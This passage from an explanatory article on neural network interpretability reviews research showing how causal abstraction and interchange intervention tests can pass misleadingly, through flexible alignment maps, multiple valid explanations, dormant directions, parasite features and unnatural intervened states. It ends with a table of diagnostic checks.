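To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A verification program then tries to prove that no input in the range makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. They remove parts of the network one at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

On four image datasets, between 33% and 63% of circuits found in the usual way met the same standard. The verified circuits all met it by construction and were about the same size as the others.

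Finding a verified circuit on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, took 90 minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second for the usual methods. The proof covers only the chosen reference images and the stated range of inputs, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

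## When a passed test shows little

A neural network can score 100% on interchange interventions even if it doesn't work the way the explanation being tested describes. The test requires that some part of the network contain information about a variable, and that changing that part change the output as predicted. But the network may never use that information to produce the output. The link between the information and the output can come from the alignment map, the invertible function that a researcher applies to the activations to expose the parts that supposedly carry each variable.

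### Alignment maps that do the computing

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a researcher may use any invertible function as the map, almost any network passes the test for any algorithm that solves the same task.

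Suppose a network computes "P and Q", where P and Q are each 0 or 1. In its last hidden layer, H₁ is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. H₂ is a different number for each of the four possible inputs, but the output depends only on H₁.

| P | Q | H₁ | H₂ | E: does P equal Q? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

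The network has already computed its output by this layer, and nothing later uses P. But an alignment map can translate each pair (H₁, H₂) into the pair (P, Q). Suppose the base input has P = 0 and Q = 1, and the source has P = 1 and Q = 0. Replacing the base's P with the source's gives (1, 1), which the map translates back into H₁ = 1 and H₂ = 3, so the network outputs true, as the algorithm "take P, then combine it with Q" predicts. Every other swap also matches the algorithm's prediction, because each combination of P and Q has its own row in the table.

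Another map can translate (H₁, H₂) into (E, Q), where E is 1 if P equals Q and 0 otherwise. "P and Q" is true exactly when E and Q are both 1, so computing E and then "E and Q" is a different algorithm for the same task, and it also scores 100%. In both cases, the map identifies the input from H₂ and sets H₁ to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

The theorem extends this trick to networks with many layers. It assumes that:

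- The possible inputs can form a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

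The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In each layer, every variable assigned to that layer has its own coordinate, and the spare coordinates preserve all information about earlier variables and earlier swaps. After a swap, the inverse map turns the changed coordinates into activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. Such a map requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

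### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then showed that flexible maps can be learned in practice. Their maps were neural networks of a kind that is always invertible.

The first experiments used hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects. The trained networks solved it more than 99% of the time. When the map was limited to rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the results of the two comparisons are harder to isolate there. With a flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave this clue about where the network makes the comparisons. Even on randomly initialised networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

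One hypothesis, that a layer keeps a copy of the first object, failed with every map. Its IIA stayed at about 50%. Further experiments suggested that the layer does contain the object's identity but that the map was too small to isolate it.

The researchers also tested indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives something in a sentence. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as in the earlier example (Mary, John, John, Mary), or ABAB. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

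The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. Only the simpler maps reflected this.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Flexible, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Flexible, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Flexible, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only once training is complete |

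### Limiting what the map may do

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis do this because passing the test shows less when non-linear maps are allowed. The restriction makes sense if networks store variables along directions in activation space, as many language model researchers assume.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small networks that repeat sequences of symbols. They store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, which a linear map can't separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. But researchers could miss one if they allow only linear maps, and they will find whatever they look for if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

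Another option is to fix the map before the test. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) simplifies a network by keeping some units and replacing the rest with constants or weighted sums of the kept ones. The state map takes the values of the kept units, and swapping a unit in the original corresponds to swapping the same unit in the simplified network. Because the map isn't learned, a high score can't come from its flexibility. But this works only when the high-level model consists of the network's own units, which rules out most hypotheses about algorithms.

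Researchers could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They debated probes in a similar way, because a complex probe can memorise a variable instead of finding it in the network. Some proposed limiting what a probe could memorise or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved. They find it intuitive that the linear map reveals more about Pythia, because the map's score rose as the model learned the task, but admit they can't justify this formally.

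However the map is restricted, it should not do the computation itself. Running the same search on an untrained network helps to check this, because any success there can't come from a learned algorithm. Another warning sign is an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) higher than the network's own accuracy. This sometimes happened even with linear maps, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

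### Testing the map on new inputs

New inputs are a good test of a map only if they differ enough from the ones used to train it. The flexible maps for the names task worked on new sentences, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A map that had captured how the model handles word order should not depend on particular names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply to the theorem on this point. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, every network the theorem covers implements every algorithm for its task. Someone who had the map could control the network as the algorithm describes. But they argue that a good explanation should also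 predict what the network will do in untested situations.

Suppose a child can solve hierarchical equality with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If our explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was too broad. Similarly, a network has to convert new kinds of input into the right values of the internal variable without the researcher's help. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is likely only if the variable is close to how the network works. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would respond to changed versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

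They also point out that Sutter and colleagues found it very hard to learn the maps that the theorem promises. This was true for the hypothesis about the first object but not for the names task, so the difficulty of finding a map is not a reliable safeguard.

### More than one explanation can pass

Even with simple maps, several algorithms can pass for the same network. Suppose a network adds three digits by storing each in its own unit and then summing the units:

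H₁ = x, H₂ = y, H₃ = z  
output = H₁ + H₂ + H₃

To test whether the network adds x and y first, a researcher can swap along the direction that changes H₁ and H₂ equally. The base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), so x + y rises from 3 to 9. The swap adds 3 to each unit, and the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted.

| Hypothesis | Units that the swap changes equally | Units after the swap | Output | Prediction |
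|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds x and y first | H₁ and H₂ | (4, 5, 3) | 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Adds y and z first | H₂ and H₃ | (1, 5.5, 6.5) | 13 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Adds x and z first | H₁ and H₃ | (4.5, 2, 6.5) | 13 | 11 + 2 = 13 |

All three hypotheses pass for every pair of inputs, although the network adds the digits in a single step. Earlier, the same source could distinguish these algorithms because the claims being tested about one location conflicted. Here each hypothesis has its own direction, so the success of one is not evidence against the others.

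Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the test for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

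Starting from two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the network with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that computed the right answers on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. Most of these explanations were incompatible, meaning that they gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

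Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

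All these networks are tiny, and nobody can run such a search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues also examined the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues point out that many explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The three hypotheses about adding digits don't conflict about any swap either. Each correctly predicts what happens along its own direction, so a researcher could use any of them to control the output.

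Uniqueness matters more when the goal is to learn which algorithm the network uses. A researcher who tested only "adds x and y first" would find an IIA of 100% and might incorrectly report that the network works in that order. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate. They suggest judging explanations by several criteria at once and requiring each one to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

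*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks share an explanation without specifying what that explanation is. The method makes altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. If the two networks work the same way, the internal activations of one should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own altered copies. A score of 1 means that the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison, and 0 means that they are always distinguishable.

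One check of the method used networks with six known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different algorithms averaged 0.43 when both sorted the numbers and 0.01 when one sorted and the other counted. For the names task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits. However, those studies were also used to identify the unimportant parts when making the altered copies for this task, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

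### Directions that join unrelated parts

Some of the swaps in the addition example left a unit at 4.5, 5.5 or 6.5, although the inputs are all whole numbers. This is harmless there because the network only adds. In other networks, a swap can create a state that activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can make a swap succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has two units. H₁ is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, but the later layers don't use it. H₂ is 0 for both kinds, but raising it to 1 would change the output. Swapping either unit alone between two inputs doesn't change the output.

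Now suppose the researcher swaps along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71). For base activations b and source activations a, the result is

new b = b + (v·a − v·b)v

where v·a measures how far a extends along v. With a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), the term in brackets is 1.41, so the swap adds 1 to each unit and gives (0, 1). H₂ has risen to 1, and the answer changes as if the network used H₁. The information came from a direction with no effect on the output, and the effect came from a direction that carried no information. Makelov and colleagues call these the disconnected and dormant directions.

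They expect such pairs to be common in the feedforward blocks of language models. These blocks compress many hidden units into a smaller output, so many directions among the hidden units don't affect that output. For the names task, they found a direction in one block that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier research had found that the block contributes almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect with facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

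Makelov and colleagues found a direction that does carry the names' positions, in the main stream of activations that connects the blocks, and supported it with further experiments on the model's internals. They therefore did not conclude that swaps along single directions are useless. They acknowledge that the suspect directions could also be explained by a block that really does represent the variable twice, with the two effects normally cancelling. They find this implausible because it would have to happen in nearly every block between two parts of a model that exchange the information.

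Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. For example, a network could store a variable in two units and later read only one of them. The direction that stores the variable would then be partly disconnected, but swapping along it would still reveal something true. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credited the examples with advancing the field.

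The reply gives good reason not to reject a direction merely because later layers ignore part of it. The original problem remains, though, because a successful swap can still use a pathway that is normally inactive.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the problem can arise without a disconnected or dormant direction. A linear map can join one direction that separates the inputs into two groups with another that changes the output, even if the network uses both for other purposes. The paper proves that such a map exists if the groups are tight and well separated compared with the change needed to alter the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

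They tested this with a made-up rule for English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Their map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, swapping the subject's "gender" along one of these coordinates strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

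No researcher would believe that rule, but a plausible hypothesis can pass in the same way. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so a person would carry a 1 and answer 91. In 18 + 11, there is nothing to carry. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for the carried 1, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find this variable using rotations, but with the slightly more flexible map they found one that worked on new sums.

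Llama did not seem to need the two coordinates for addition. Removing both lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. The researchers treat this as strong evidence rather than proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated.

The researchers also moved the activations to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. For both false features, the groups of inputs differed along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The comparison is useful, but the definition of a parasite feature depends on two directions being causally unrelated, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to define in a network.

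### States that the network never reaches by itself

Some swaps are bound to create unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves this for swaps of single coordinates. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In practice, three common methods, including distributed alignment search, shifted language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

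Differences between intervened and natural activations are often harmless. If a difference doesn't change what later layers compute, it can't affect a claim about the output, though it might affect a claim about individual connections. The paper gives an example where the difference matters. A network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural members of class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and members of class B activate none. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the activations of two members of B. The network now assigns both to A, but it assigns one of them only because unit 3 is active, which never happens for natural inputs. The test succeeds without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

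Such a state can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a separate signal can push the network towards a class C. After the intervention, a signal between 0.75 and 1 is enough, but it is too weak in any natural state. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss the change.

One remedy is to train the alignment map with an added penalty that keeps swapped states close to the average of natural states with the same values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the distance from the natural distribution without lowering IIA, as long as the penalty was small. In a simulated task, it cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the maps worked better on classes left out of training. But a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the swap avoids hidden pathways.

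### Checks to run after a pass

Each check below can expose a misleading pass, but none is enough on its own. In the "P and Q" example, the network reaches every swapped state naturally, so comparing activations would not reveal the problem. The false carry variable passed on new sums, so held-out inputs of the same kind did not expose it.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
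| Run the same search on an untrained copy of the network | The untrained copy also scores high | False features that depend on directions created by training |
| Test on inputs that differ in kind, such as sentences with new names | IIA falls sharply | False features that extend to the new inputs |
| Test rival algorithms and an absurd hypothesis with the same kind of map | A rival or the absurd hypothesis also passes | Rivals that nobody thought of |
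| Compare swapped activations with natural ones, using the variation among natural ones as a baseline | Swapped activations lie much further away | Maps that produce only natural states |
| Remove the part that supposedly holds the variable | The network performs the task as well as before | Parts that matter but have a backup |
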